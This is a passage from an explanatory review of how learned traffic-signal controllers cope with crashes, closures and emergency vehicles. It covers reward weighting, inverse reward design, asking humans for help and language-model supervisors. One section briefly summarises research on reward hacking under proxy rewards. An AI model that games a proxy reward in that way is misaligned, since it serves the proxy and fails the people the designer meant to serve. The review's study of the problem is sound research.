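A state can also have several learners with different rewards. Each rates the available actions, and the program combines the ratings by a vote. Suppose one learner minimises total waiting and rates green for the main road at 10 and green for the side street at 4. A second learner, whose reward covers ambulances, rates them at 0 and 5. If the program adds the ratings, the main road wins by 10 to 9 and the ambulance waits, so voting needs weights too.

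Ghanadbashi tested reward machines only in a simulated factory with sixteen machine tools. The scheduler took each order through six steps, from picking it from the queue to sending out the finished product. One version used a single learner for the first step and the other used three, with rewards for meeting due dates, reducing waiting and respecting priorities. The table shows average changes from the baseline, which mostly used random choices and simple queueing rules.

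| Measure | One learner | Three learners with voting |
|---|---|---|
| Orders processed | +12% | +17% |
| Use of machine tools | +11% | +16% |
| Waiting time | −9% | −1% |
| Failed orders | −54% | −32% |

Voting increased output but lost most of the improvement in waiting time and much of that in failed orders. Ghanadbashi concludes that simple voting works poorly when objectives conflict. The reward machine's six states matched the routine steps of every order, so the experiment did not test how well the machine grows after an unexpected event.

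### What the traffic simulations tested

The thesis reports two traffic experiments. The first used a grid of 16 junctions and compared three learning methods with and without OntoDeM. Q-learning and SARSA are older methods that estimate the return from each action, and DQN makes the same kind of estimate with a neural network. In some scenarios, ambulances, fuel trucks and trailers appeared among the ordinary traffic. OntoDeM changed the ambulances' average waiting time as follows:

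| Where special vehicles appeared | Frequency | Q-learning | SARSA | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads | Low | −1% | −96% | −98% |
| Parallel roads | High | −45% | −60% | −79% |
| Intersecting roads | Low | +12% | −82% | −52% |
| Intersecting roads | High | −53% | −78% | +37% |
| Random roads | Low | −67% | −92% | −95% |
| Random roads | High | −35% | −91% | −91% |

The results for fuel trucks and trailers varied as widely, from a 99% reduction to an 82% increase. Waiting time rose in 5 of 72 comparisons across all three vehicle types, including two scenarios with missing or noisy sensor data. Four of those five were on intersecting roads, where special vehicles can compete for the same green light.

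Each result averages only ten runs, and special vehicles are rare, so even large changes may be due to chance. With DQN and half of the vehicles' waiting times hidden, OntoDeM cut ambulance waiting by 64%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These scenarios provide some evidence for the bonus. The grid's congestion scenario comes closest in the thesis to testing a newly made goal. Ghanadbashi created queues of more than ten vehicles at every second junction, and ordinary vehicles waited less under OntoDeM than under the baselines. OntoDeM was less effective there than in the scenarios with special vehicles, and no lane was closed.

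The second experiment did include closures. It simulated about one square kilometre of central Dublin, with 29 signalised junctions and nearly 1,500 vehicles, for 2,000 seconds from 7:30 in the morning. Accidents closed roads or lanes at random places near the signals. The results, averaged over more than 300 training runs, were as follows:

| Measure in the closure scenario | DQN | DQN with OntoDeM |
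|---|---|---|
| Average waiting time (seconds) | 140.70 | 122.77 |
| Average travel time (seconds) | 269.10 | 256.81 |
| Average delay (seconds) | 189.39 | 175.53 |
| Completed trips | 1,143.58 | 1,171.77 |

Waiting fell by 13%, and about 28 more drivers finished their trips. But OntoDeM left the reward unchanged in this scenario and used action exploration, in which rules from the ontology choose some of the signal's actions and the learned policy chooses the rest. The rules' share grows as unforeseen events become more frequent. With one event every two minutes, for example, the rules and the learned policy each have half the weight. The result suggests that traffic rules can help a learned controller around a closure, which is closer to the view that the controller needs better information.

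For each of the four measures in this scenario, Ghanadbashi gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. All four match, to six decimal places, the p-values for another scenario, in which half of the vehicles' waiting times were hidden. The reduction in waiting is also 17.93 seconds in both scenarios, although the waiting times themselves differ. A rank test like the one in the thesis can easily repeat a p-value when there are only ten runs, but four matches across hundreds of runs are hard to explain by chance. A copying error is more likely, so the closure result needs to be repeated independently.

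### Changing the weights without retraining

A new reward has no effect on a fixed policy until the controller learns from it, and relearning on a live road can make traffic worse. Engineers can instead train a single policy for a range of rewards and let operators choose among them later. Adam and Schmidtner (2026) did this for bus priority in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, arguing that a transport agency's priorities change with the time of day and during disruptions.

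Their controller estimates two returns for each phase, one for bus delay ($Q_{\text{bus}}$) and one for the delay of all vehicles ($Q_{\text{all}}$). An operator sets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the controller picks the phase with the highest value of

$$w\,Q_{\text{bus}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{all}}$$

Suppose the two estimates are −10 and −60 for giving the bus a green, and −30 and −40 for giving the main road one. When $w$ is 0.3, the totals are −45 and −37, so the main road gets the green. When $w$ is 0.7, they are −25 and −33, so the bus gets it. The weight varied at random during training so that the network learned estimates for the whole range. The reward for all vehicles also included a penalty when the most delayed tenth of the other vehicles had an average delay of more than 120 seconds.

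At a simulated New York junction, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 cut average bus delay from 16.6 to 11.3 seconds but increased other vehicles' delay from 10.1 to 12.3 seconds. At a Chicago junction, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 increased delay for both groups, from 30.7 to 32.9 seconds for buses and from 58.3 to 65.3 seconds for other vehicles. The controller still did much better there than fixed timing, which delayed both groups by more than 90 seconds.

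Adam and Schmidtner tested changed conditions by reducing the number of buses, but did not close a lane. The method should suit events that change priorities but leave the road intact. For example, an operator could give an ambulance priority immediately if the controller had a similar weight for emergency vehicles. A blocked approach is harder because both estimates come from training on open roads, and changing $w$ cannot correct them. Also, the operator can re-weight only the objectives in the training reward, so a controller trained on bus and vehicle delay has no weight to raise to prevent spillback.

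### Rewards written by language models

A language model might write a reward that nobody prepared in advance. The best-known method is Eureka, from the chip company NVIDIA. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) explains that Eureka gives a language model the code of a simulated environment and asks it for reward functions in Python. Eureka then trains a policy on each candidate, measures the results and has the model improve the most promising ones.

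Eureka compares candidate rewards using a fitness function, a separate score for how well each trained policy performed. It can find a reward that is easier to learn from, but somebody would still have to decide whether a signal's score should be average waiting, the longest wait or the ambulance's arrival time. If it is average waiting, the search will favour rewards that reduce average waiting, including after a crash. Each candidate also needs its own training run, which makes the method hard to use during an incident that lasts half an hour.

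Another approach has the language model judge traffic instead of writing formulas. In *C$^2$T* (2026), a model reads pairs of short traffic descriptions and picks the better one. A small scoring program learns from those choices, and its score becomes part of the signal's reward. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) also uses feedback from AI models during training to balance several objectives. Such a model might rate sending more cars into a street full of stationary ones as bad, which a local waiting-time reward misses. But *C$^2$T* collects all of its judgements before training, so its reward does not change when a crash occurs.

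No one seems to have published a test of rewriting a signal's reward during a crash or closure, either by adjusting its weights or by asking a language model to rewrite it. Wei and colleagues, who used a language model to reset saturation flows after incidents, doubt that such models can do much for learned controllers. They accept that a language model can interpret an objective, but argue that it can't make the specific changes a learned controller needs, so the controller may still behave unsafely.

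Some recent systems skip the reward and have the language model write the control program itself. In *SignalClaw*, Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a model write short programs that score each phase from the number of vehicles, their spacing and their waiting. Over 30 generations, they ran each program for a simulated hour and gave the model feedback on delays and queues. The fitness score weighted delay at 0.4, queue length at 0.4 and throughput at 0.2 throughout. *EvoSignal* (2026) also evolves programs, starting from several strategies, and allows different control objectives.

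*SignalClaw* has separate programs for emergency vehicles, incidents, buses, congestion and normal traffic. When an event occurs, a dispatcher switches to the matching program, so the signal's behaviour changes at once without relearning. Emergency vehicles were delayed by 11.2 to 18.5 seconds, compared with 42.3 to 72.3 under max-pressure control, although max-pressure received no information about the events. The main reported gains are for emergency vehicles and buses, so they provide little evidence about performance on blocked roads.

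The dispatcher also follows a fixed order of priority, with emergency vehicles first and incidents second. If an ambulance arrives at a crash, the emergency program takes over from the incident program. Lei and colleagues chose that order in advance, just as the designer of an ordinary reward chooses its weights.

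## The view that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wanted

Rewriting a signal's reward during an incident only helps if a person or program can work out what the new reward should be. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the old reward as evidence. A designer pictures certain situations and writes a reward that leads to good behaviour in them. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but weak evidence about any others. A controller that follows the formula literally after a crash is applying it in a situation where nobody has checked it.

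Inverse reward design works back from the written reward to the one the designer meant. This produces a range of possible rewards, and the controller then avoids actions that would be bad under some of them.

### Working backwards from the weights

The method describes a course of action $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as total waiting time. Each feature has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum:

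$$r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(\xi)$$

The designer has true weights $w^*$ in mind but can't state them exactly, and writes down proxy weights $\tilde w$ instead. The designer judges those by how a controller behaves with them in a training environment $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of that behaviour. The probability of writing $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

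The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is the true reward that the proxy earns in training. The constant $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. When $\beta$ is 0, the designer picks weights at random. When $\beta$ is 1, a proxy that earns 2 more units of true reward than another is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely to be written.

Bayes' rule turns this around, to give the probability that some candidate weights $w$ are the true ones:

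$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\!\left(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the prior, the probability of $w$ before anyone has seen the written reward. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate that rated all behaviour highly would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

A controller could now plan with the average of the plausible weights, but that would throw away the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample $W$ of weights from the distribution and choose the course of action that does best under the worst of them:

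$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{w \in W}\; w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

### Cars released towards a closure

In the earlier example, a crash has shut the far end of a street. Ten cars are waiting to enter that street and six are waiting to cross to an open road. Twenty seconds of green saves 200 vehicle-seconds of waiting at the junction if it goes to the ten cars, and 120 if it goes to the six.

Give the reward two features: vehicle-seconds saved, with a weight of 1, and cars released towards a closure, with a weight of $w_2$. The designer never thought about the second, so its written weight is zero. On an ordinary day nothing is closed and the feature is zero whatever the signal does. The product $w_2 \times 0$ then drops out of the exponential, and out of $\tilde Z(w)$ as well. If the prior treats the two weights as independent, what remains is

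$$P(w_2 \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) = P(w_2)$$

The traffic on the training days would have been exactly the same if the designer had written −500 instead of zero, so the zero carries no information about closures.

Suppose the prior allows anything from −50 to +50, where −50 means that sending one car towards the closure is as bad as 50 vehicle-seconds of waiting. The rewards for the next 20 seconds are:

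| Green goes to | $w_2 = -50$ | $w_2 = 0$ | $w_2 = +50$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cars, closed street | −300 | 200 | 700 | −300 |
| Six cars, open road | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Nobody (all red) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A literal controller uses the middle column, where the weight is zero, and fills the closed street. A controller that plans with the average weight does the same, because the average is also zero. The cautious controller gives the six cars the green, and would do so for any range of weights that extends below −8, where the two greens are equally good.

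However, the caution comes entirely from the prior. A controller that planned for a half-hour closure would count up to 1,800 vehicle-seconds for each of the ten cars it held at the junction. A penalty of 50 is trivial by comparison, so the controller would still let them into the closed street. Somebody has to decide how bad the worst plausible weight is, and data from ordinary days can't help. This is still less work than writing a separate penalty for every kind of incident, since one wide range can cover all the features that are zero in training.

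The controller also needs data showing that the street is closed, and a learned controller would have to train under the worst-case rule before it could follow that rule.

### Lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a robot crossing a grid. The designer wants it to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and writes a reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

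In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for lava that is always zero in training, like the closure feature at the junction. A robot that followed the written reward drove through the lava when that was the shortest route, while one that used inverse reward design went around it.

In a second version, the robot had two sensors that agreed on every training map. On the test maps, one sensor registers the new terrain as grass and the other registers it as the target. The written reward relies on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors recognise. The same problem can occur at junctions, where a low count from a wire loop and a short queue on camera both indicate an empty lane on an ordinary day. Behind a wreck, the loop still counts zero, but the camera shows a long queue. A controller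 that treated the two as equally plausible measures would not assume the lane was empty.

The hardest version had no lava feature. Each square gave the robot 50 raw numbers, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer's reward was fitted to 1,000 samples of three terrains, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The cautious robot, which used inverse reward design, still mostly avoided lava, because its readings there were unlike anything in the samples and the plausible rewards gave them different values. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier labelled some lava squares as targets. The cautious robot did worse because the written reward was no longer a linear function of the raw numbers, which made it harder both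 to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour and to work out how uncertain that reward was.

The maps are small and artificial, and the robot moves the same way on all of them. A crash also changes how traffic moves, so the experiments cover only the reward part of the problem.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

The variants that followed try to learn more from the designer before the system goes into use.

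In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the program ask the designer questions. Their example is a flight-booking assistant whose designer dislikes overnight flights but never mentions it, because the best flight in training leaves by day. The program asks the designer to choose between two rewards, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. The choice shows how much avoiding an overnight flight is worth to them. With simulated designers, about five small questions like this led to better choices in new environments than the original method did.

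This wouldn't determine the weight for closures. The overnight flight was on the training list, so it could be asked about even though the assistant never picked it, but the training days at the junction include no closures to ask about. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training.

Another approach is to write several rewards. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate one for each of $N$ environments, then combine them:

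$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

Researchers recruited 30 people to design rewards for a grid and 60 to design them for a robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. People took 51.4% less time on average when they wrote a separate reward for each environment than when they wrote one reward for all the environments at once. The shortfall from ideal behaviour in new environments was also 69.8% smaller. The task was easier than real design because the experimenters showed people the path they were meant to produce.

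A city could use this to write one reward for an ordinary morning and another for a closed street. Only the second would give evidence about $w_2$. In the example, the designer would lower that weight until the signal stopped filling the street, which happens at −8. Weights of −9 and −900 produce the same behaviour there, so the controller would learn that the true weight is probably below −8, but little about how far below.

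The designer still has to think of the closure. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that does part of this work. It searches a large set of simulated environments for the one where the designer's revised reward would narrow down the true weights the most. The designer revises the reward for that environment, and the search starts again. In a study, 14 robotics experts designed rewards for a car merging into the left lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The rewards they wrote with the program's help led to fewer faults, such as collisions and leaving the road, than those they wrote after seeing random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the car crashed.

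If the designer notices that a feature is missing, the program can add it and recompute the probabilities from all the earlier rewards. For a junction, a simulator with random closures could show an engineer the full street before a real crash caused it. But the search covers only what the simulator can generate, and He and Dragan warn that a system can still fail unexpectedly if real conditions are drastically different.

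### Uncertain rewards since then

Recent work has moved towards larger problems and more general kinds of uncertainty. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer a range of rewards from an expert's behaviour rather than from a written formula. They have done this using the raw screen images of two Atari games. They also show the effect of caution in a small example, where a robot can reach its goal through one square of unknown reward or by a longer detour. If it plans with the average reward, it values the short cut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. If it subtracts two standard deviations for uncertainty, the value of the short cut falls to 2.7 and the robot takes the detour.

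A city could apply this to records of how police officers ran junctions by hand after crashes. Unlike the reward written for ordinary days, those records would contain evidence about closures.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on the definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the proxy and the true reward are correlated under ordinary behaviour. They plan against the worst reward that has the required correlation $r$ with the proxy:

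$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_r}\; J(\pi, R)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_r$ is the set of all such rewards and $J(\pi, R)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. In tests that included Pan and colleagues' highway simulation, this method gave better worst-case results than the earlier method of staying close to a trusted policy.

The problem of the undetermined weight is more extreme in situations that ordinary behaviour never reaches, because there the correlation puts no limit on the reward and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers only policies that stay within the situations ordinary behaviour reaches, and they excluded runs that left them from the worst-case scores. A closed street puts the controller outside those situations from the start. They also have no principled way to choose $r$, which sets the degree of caution, so they searched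 for a good value in each environment (0.3 in the highway simulation). *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes a less drastic approach, which is to learn less from rewards that are likely to be wrong.

None of these experiments involved a traffic signal.

### No harmless default

A robot can be cautious by stopping. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a safe fixed objective would need an impractical amount of information from its designer. They assume that simple or random behaviour does no great harm. In one of their examples, a program maintains the software for an energy grid, and if it does nothing, the grid runs as it did before.

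A signal that does nothing and holds all sixteen cars at red still adds 320 vehicle-seconds of waiting every 20 seconds, and the queues grow until they block the junctions behind them.

This does not happen in the example, because ordinary days provide plenty of evidence that waiting is bad. Only one weight is in doubt, and the open road gives the cautious controller a good alternative. The problem arises when every option has something new about it. Suppose the open road is now a signed diversion past a school, and the weight on cars sent along it could also be as low as −50. Its worst case becomes 120 − 300 = −180, so all red, which scores zero, is the best choice. A longer queue doesn't change this over 20 seconds, since each extra car adds 20 vehicle-seconds of benefit and 50 of possible harm. The signal stays red unless the controller looks more than 50 seconds ahead, when the certain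 harm of holding each car exceeds the possible harm of releasing it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that worst-case planning needs a reference point to measure every action against. Designers can choose this reference point. If they choose one of the available actions, the controller picks that action unless another is better under every plausible weight.

An obvious reference for a junction is its old fixed-time plan. Suppose the plan would let five cars into the closed street and three onto the open road, saving 160 vehicle-seconds, while serving the six would save only 120. If $w_2$ might be zero, serving the six could be 40 vehicle-seconds worse than the plan, so a cautious controller keeps to the plan and goes on sending cars into the closed street, which the caution was supposed to prevent.

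The average of the features in training worked best as the reference in the lava tests. At the junction, that average includes zero cars released towards a closure, so it gives the same ranking as the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the average's success in their tests to the similarity between the training and test maps, where the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. A junction may have a similarly familiar option after a minor closure, but probably not after one that diverts traffic onto every approach.

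Worst-case planning also avoids surprises that would help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. If the police open a bus lane to all traffic to get cars past a crash, the cautious controller would leave the lane empty, because "cars released into the bus lane" is another feature that was always zero.

### A feature that registers the change

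All of this assumes that the controller's input after an accident or closure differs from its input on an ordinary day. The robot with 50 raw readings didn't need lava to be labelled because lava changed the readings. If a wreck and a red light produce the same inputs, as they can for the controller that Kwesiga and colleagues built, every plausible reward leads to the usual action, so the controller does not become more cautious.

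Camera images would be more promising, since cones and flashing lights look unlike ordinary traffic. But if software reduces the image to a queue length before the controller receives it, that evidence is lost. The features must also be rich enough to express what the designer wants. For example, a reward that is linear in the red, green and blue values of each square is unlikely to capture a dislike of lava.

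### Asking somebody

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the uncertainty would be better used to ask the designer follow-up questions. A human operator could tell the controller whether to send cars into the closed street or whether the bus lane is open.

If an answer takes a minute and the controller serves the open road in the meantime, the delay is 60 seconds for each of the ten cars, or 600 vehicle-seconds. That is modest for an incident lasting half an hour, provided that one answer covers the whole incident. A controller that makes a decision every five seconds could not ask about each one, because it would have to make twelve more decisions before the first answer arrived.

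How often a program has to ask is a question with some theory behind it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general a program must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a disaster eventually. The rate of asking can fall to zero if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and advice carries over between similar situations. They write the second condition as

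$$\left|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

where $m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in situation $x$, $\mu$ is the chance of avoiding disaster, and $L$ is a constant. The loss from using advice given for another situation $x'$ can be no greater than $L$ times the distance between the two. If a wreck and a red light produce identical inputs, that distance is zero. The condition then requires the same advice to be equally good for both, which is false, and the program has no cue to ask.

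*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from avoiding disaster to earning a high reward, again while asking for help less and less often. Both papers deal with irreversible mistakes. Most badly chosen green lights are less serious because the queue eventually clears, so a signal could ask less often and sometimes guess. An ambulance stuck in a full street is an exception.

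The guarantees also concern long-run behaviour. If a junction has only two or three serious closures a year, each different, its signal controller will still encounter unfamiliar situations years after installation, and someone will have to be on duty to answer its queries.

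## The view that incidents should be handed to a supervisor

A controller that asks for help still controls the junction between answers. A simpler arrangement is to let it run ordinary traffic on an ordinary reward, and to hand the junction to a person or program with wider knowledge when something goes wrong. The reward then doesn't have to cover crashes, because the learned controller isn't making the decisions during them.

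### Who takes over today

Cities already handle incidents in roughly this way. A police officer at a crash can switch the signals to manual at the roadside cabinet or direct traffic by hand. Operators in a control room watch cameras and change signal timings remotely. The control system may also store plans for closures that engineers can foresee, such as a motorway closure that sends traffic onto a parallel street, and an operator switches on the relevant plan.

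Ambulances and fire engines often get automatic green lights through a system called preemption. A transmitter on the vehicle requests a green. The signal runs its yellow and all-red intervals, gives the vehicle's approach a green, holds it until the vehicle has passed, and returns to its normal plan. Buses usually get a weaker form, called priority, which lengthens a green or starts the next one early.

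Preemption solves the earlier example of one ambulance against twelve cars. The learned policy does not control the signal until the ambulance has gone, so nobody has to choose how heavily to weight the ambulance's delay. Preemption does not help with the full street, though, and a tow truck on its way to the crash usually has no transmitter to trigger it.

The other arrangements are also limited, because an officer has to travel to the scene and a stored plan covers only the closures somebody anticipated. Language-model supervisors are an attempt to provide something like the officer's general knowledge without the wait.

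### A language model that receives a crash report

In LLM-Assisted Light, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, the supervisor is GPT-4 Turbo, with no extra training on traffic. It works entirely from text. A typical decision goes like this:

1. A prompt sets out the job, the traffic rules and the available software tools.
2. The model calls tools that return the junction's layout, its phases, how full each lane is and how long the queues are, up to 150 metres back.
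3. Another tool reports anything unusual, such as a crash or an ambulance.
4. A further tool returns the phase that a learned controller would choose. This controller, UniTSA, trained on a queue-length reward.
5. The model accepts that phase or picks another, and explains why. If the answer is in the wrong format, it has to try again.

There is no fixed trigger for taking over, so the model can depart from the learned controller's advice at any decision.

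In one worked example, a crash has blocked a road leading out of the junction. The model rules out the two phases that send cars towards the blocked road. One of the remaining two has just had a green and its queues have shortened, so the model picks the other. That choice is the right answer to the full-street problem, and it required no change to the reward.

The roadblock test covered a three-way junction, a four-way junction and a network of 18 junctions in Shanghai. Random roadblocks closed lanes for 10% of the simulated time. The table gives average travel time in seconds, first for a test with ambulances but no roadblocks, then for the roadblock test.

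| Controller | Three-way | Four-way | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Assisted Light | 63.9 → 66.5 | 70.0 → 72.0 | 411.8 → 435.7 |
| UniTSA alone | 67.8 → 79.8 | 64.0 → 81.7 | 398.4 → 467.3 |
| IntelliLight (another learned controller) | 62.8 → 68.0 | 78.5 → 81.0 | 461.9 → 494.7 |
| Max-pressure | 63.9 → 73.8 | 103.6 → 115.6 | 462.0 → 512.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo without the tools | 77.4 → 80.0 | 87.7 → 93.0 | 493.6 → 490.5 |

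In Shanghai, the supervised system was slower than UniTSA without roadblocks but 32 seconds faster with them, as expected under this view. With roadblocks, its average waiting time was 86.9 seconds, compared with 97.2 for UniTSA, and emergency vehicles waited 23.0 seconds instead of 70.8.

The results for the single junctions are less convincing. IntelliLight had no supervisor, yet the roadblocks at the four-way junction added only 2.5 seconds to its time. The language model without tools had slightly shorter times in Shanghai when roads were blocked, presumably by chance, so differences of a few seconds mean little.

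The comparison also can't separate the effect of the model's judgement from that of the crash report, which the learned controllers didn't receive. A short rule excluding every phase that leads to a blocked exit would have led to the same choice in the worked example, but the experiment didn't test one.

### A supervisor with cameras

*VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from camera images instead of a text report, whose quality depends on its writer. A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, describes the traffic on each approach. A language model then uses the descriptions to choose which part of the system will control the signal. In normal conditions, a learned controller trained on queue length picks the phase. If there is an emergency vehicle or some other abnormal condition, three further language-model steps rearrange the descriptions by phase,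 choose a phase, and check that the signal can switch to it. After repeated failures at the last step, the learned controller picks the phase instead.

The tests simulated one junction each in Songdo (South Korea), Hong Kong and Massy (France), using traffic recorded there. In Songdo, emergency vehicles waited 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 22.0 under the best learned controller. In Hong Kong they waited 2.2 seconds instead of 5.2. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary traffic slowed by under 1%, but that holds only in Songdo. Average travel time was 4.5% longer in Hong Kong and 5.4% longer in Massy than under the fastest learned controller.

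The samples were small. The half-hour recordings contained 22, 17 and 7 emergency vehicles, and the tests used only the last ten minutes of each.

None of the tests included a crash or a closure, and it is unclear whether the system would detect one. The vision model is instructed to report the level of congestion and any special vehicles, and to avoid speculation. It might report a wreck with no police car beside it as "heavy congestion", which the next model could reasonably treat as routine.

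### One model at every junction

*Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called REG-TSC. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, controls each junction all the time, so there is no separate learned controller to override. The model switches from brief to long reasoning when an emergency vehicle is at the junction or its planned route passes through the junction.

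The model receives a text description of the lanes, phases and queues, with counts of approaching vehicles in three distance bands. In an emergency, it also receives the emergency vehicle's route, position and speed. A search then finds the most relevant advice in a library that another language model distilled from past emergencies. The model uses that advice to analyse the situation, predict when the emergency vehicle will arrive and how the queues will change under each phase, and choose a phase.

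Li and colleagues simulated networks of 17, 19 and 177 junctions in Jinan, Hangzhou and Beijing, each with two levels of traffic and, again, no road closures. Switching off the emergency reasoning made emergency vehicles wait longer in all six settings. The largest difference was in lighter Hangzhou traffic, where they waited 28.8 seconds with it and 110.8 without. In heavier Hangzhou traffic they waited 129.7 seconds with it, and three of the rival methods did better, the best at 111.2. Each run had only six emergency vehicles, so one vehicle stuck for five minutes adds 50 seconds to the average.

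Only the oldest of these three systems had to handle a blocked road. The other two focus on ambulances, which preemption already deals with, and neither study compares its system with preemption.

### Response time

VLMLight took between 9.4 and 11.5 seconds per decision on a machine with five A100 graphics processors. Describing the images took about half of that time. REG-TSC averaged 4.1 seconds per decision.

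A sample case from REG-TSC shows how waiting for a supervisor can delay an ambulance. The ambulance is 277 metres from the stop line and travelling at 17.4 metres per second, so it would arrive in 15.9 seconds. Five cars are queuing in its lane. If the signal needs three seconds of yellow before it can change, and each car takes two seconds to clear, the change must begin 13 seconds before the ambulance arrives. Preemption triggered by then would cause no delay. A supervisor consulted when the ambulance is at 277 metres would delay it by about one second if it answered in 4.1 seconds, and by nearly nine if it answered in 11.5.

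Wang and colleagues reply that their system responds within the minimum green of ten seconds plus three of yellow, so an answer is ready before the signal could change. That is true when the signal has just turned green, but the answer is still based on the road as it was 11 seconds earlier. The published control loops of LLM-Assisted Light and VLMLight also advance the simulated clock only after the decision is made. Simulated traffic stands still while the model runs, so the ambulance figures probably exclude the delay.

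The objection is much weaker for closures, because a half-hour closure lasts far longer than 11 seconds. A supervisor could remove the useless phases once and let the learned controller choose among the rest.

Newer systems are faster. *SIGMA* (2026) uses a small language model that took 1.18 seconds to interpret an emergency instruction, a delay its designers still consider high. *VLALight* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model trained to choose a signal phase directly from video, and to reason at length only when that improves the result enough to justify the extra computation.

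The first stage of that training could teach the model to respond badly to incidents. Zhang and colleagues sorted their examples by the gap in queue length between the two phases with the longest queues. When the gap was five vehicles or more, the example trained the model to give the green to the longest queue without reasoning first. In the earlier case of 40 cars behind a crash and 15 on the cross street, the gap is 25, so the model would learn to give the green to the cars that can't move. Later training on traffic outcomes could correct this, but presumably only if it included blocked roads.

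### Wrong facts

A supervisor's speed does not help if its information is wrong. Wang and colleagues replaced VLMLight's 32-billion-parameter vision model with a 7-billion-parameter version. The table shows the average travel time of emergency vehicles in seconds.

| Junction | IntelliLight, no supervisor | VLMLight, larger vision model | VLMLight, smaller vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songdo | 70.0 | 49.9 | 76.1 |
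| Hong Kong | 33.2 | 13.5 | 30.3 |
| Massy | 54.8 | 45.4 | 62.6 |

With the smaller model, emergency vehicles at two of the three junctions fared worse than they did with no supervisor. Wang and colleagues think the model missed some emergency vehicles and mistook ordinary vehicles for emergency ones. Using smaller models for the text-only steps made far less difference. Reasoning can also go wrong. When Wei and colleagues tested their weight-setting supervisor without step-by-step reasoning, the share of elderly pedestrians who got across in time fell from 30% to 16% with one language model and to 4% with the other.

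Designers usually add a check that the signal can show the phase the supervisor chose, and fall back on the learned controller if it can't. The check doesn't catch a mistaken choice that is still a valid phase, such as a green light for an ambulance that isn't there.

If the supervisor relies on a report, the report can arrive late or remain active because nobody cancels it. If ten cars a minute arrive on an approach and the supervisor keeps withholding its green light for ten minutes after the lane reopens, a hundred cars will be waiting in a queue 700 metres long. This problem did not arise in LLM-Assisted Light because its reports came from the simulator.

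In *ReasonLight*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the supervisor camera images, sensor counts and the learned controller's proposed phase, so the counts can compensate for a model that misjudges queues from images. They tested it on emergency vehicles and temporary lane closures, neither of which the learned controller had trained on. Their headline result, a reduction in waiting of up to 88.7%, is for emergency vehicles.

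GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the main models in these experiments, are well behind what is available in late 2026, so their error rates probably overstate those of current models. Even a better model can't make up for a closure report that nobody has sent, or see past a lorry parked in front of the camera. VLMLight's simulator had no rain, darkness, pedestrians or bicycles, so its results are little guide to how often real camera images would cause errors. Traffic-R1, a language model that runs ten junctions in a Chinese city, shows that such models can work on real streets, but its published result is a shorter average queue, with no separate figures for crashes.

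### When every junction needs help at once

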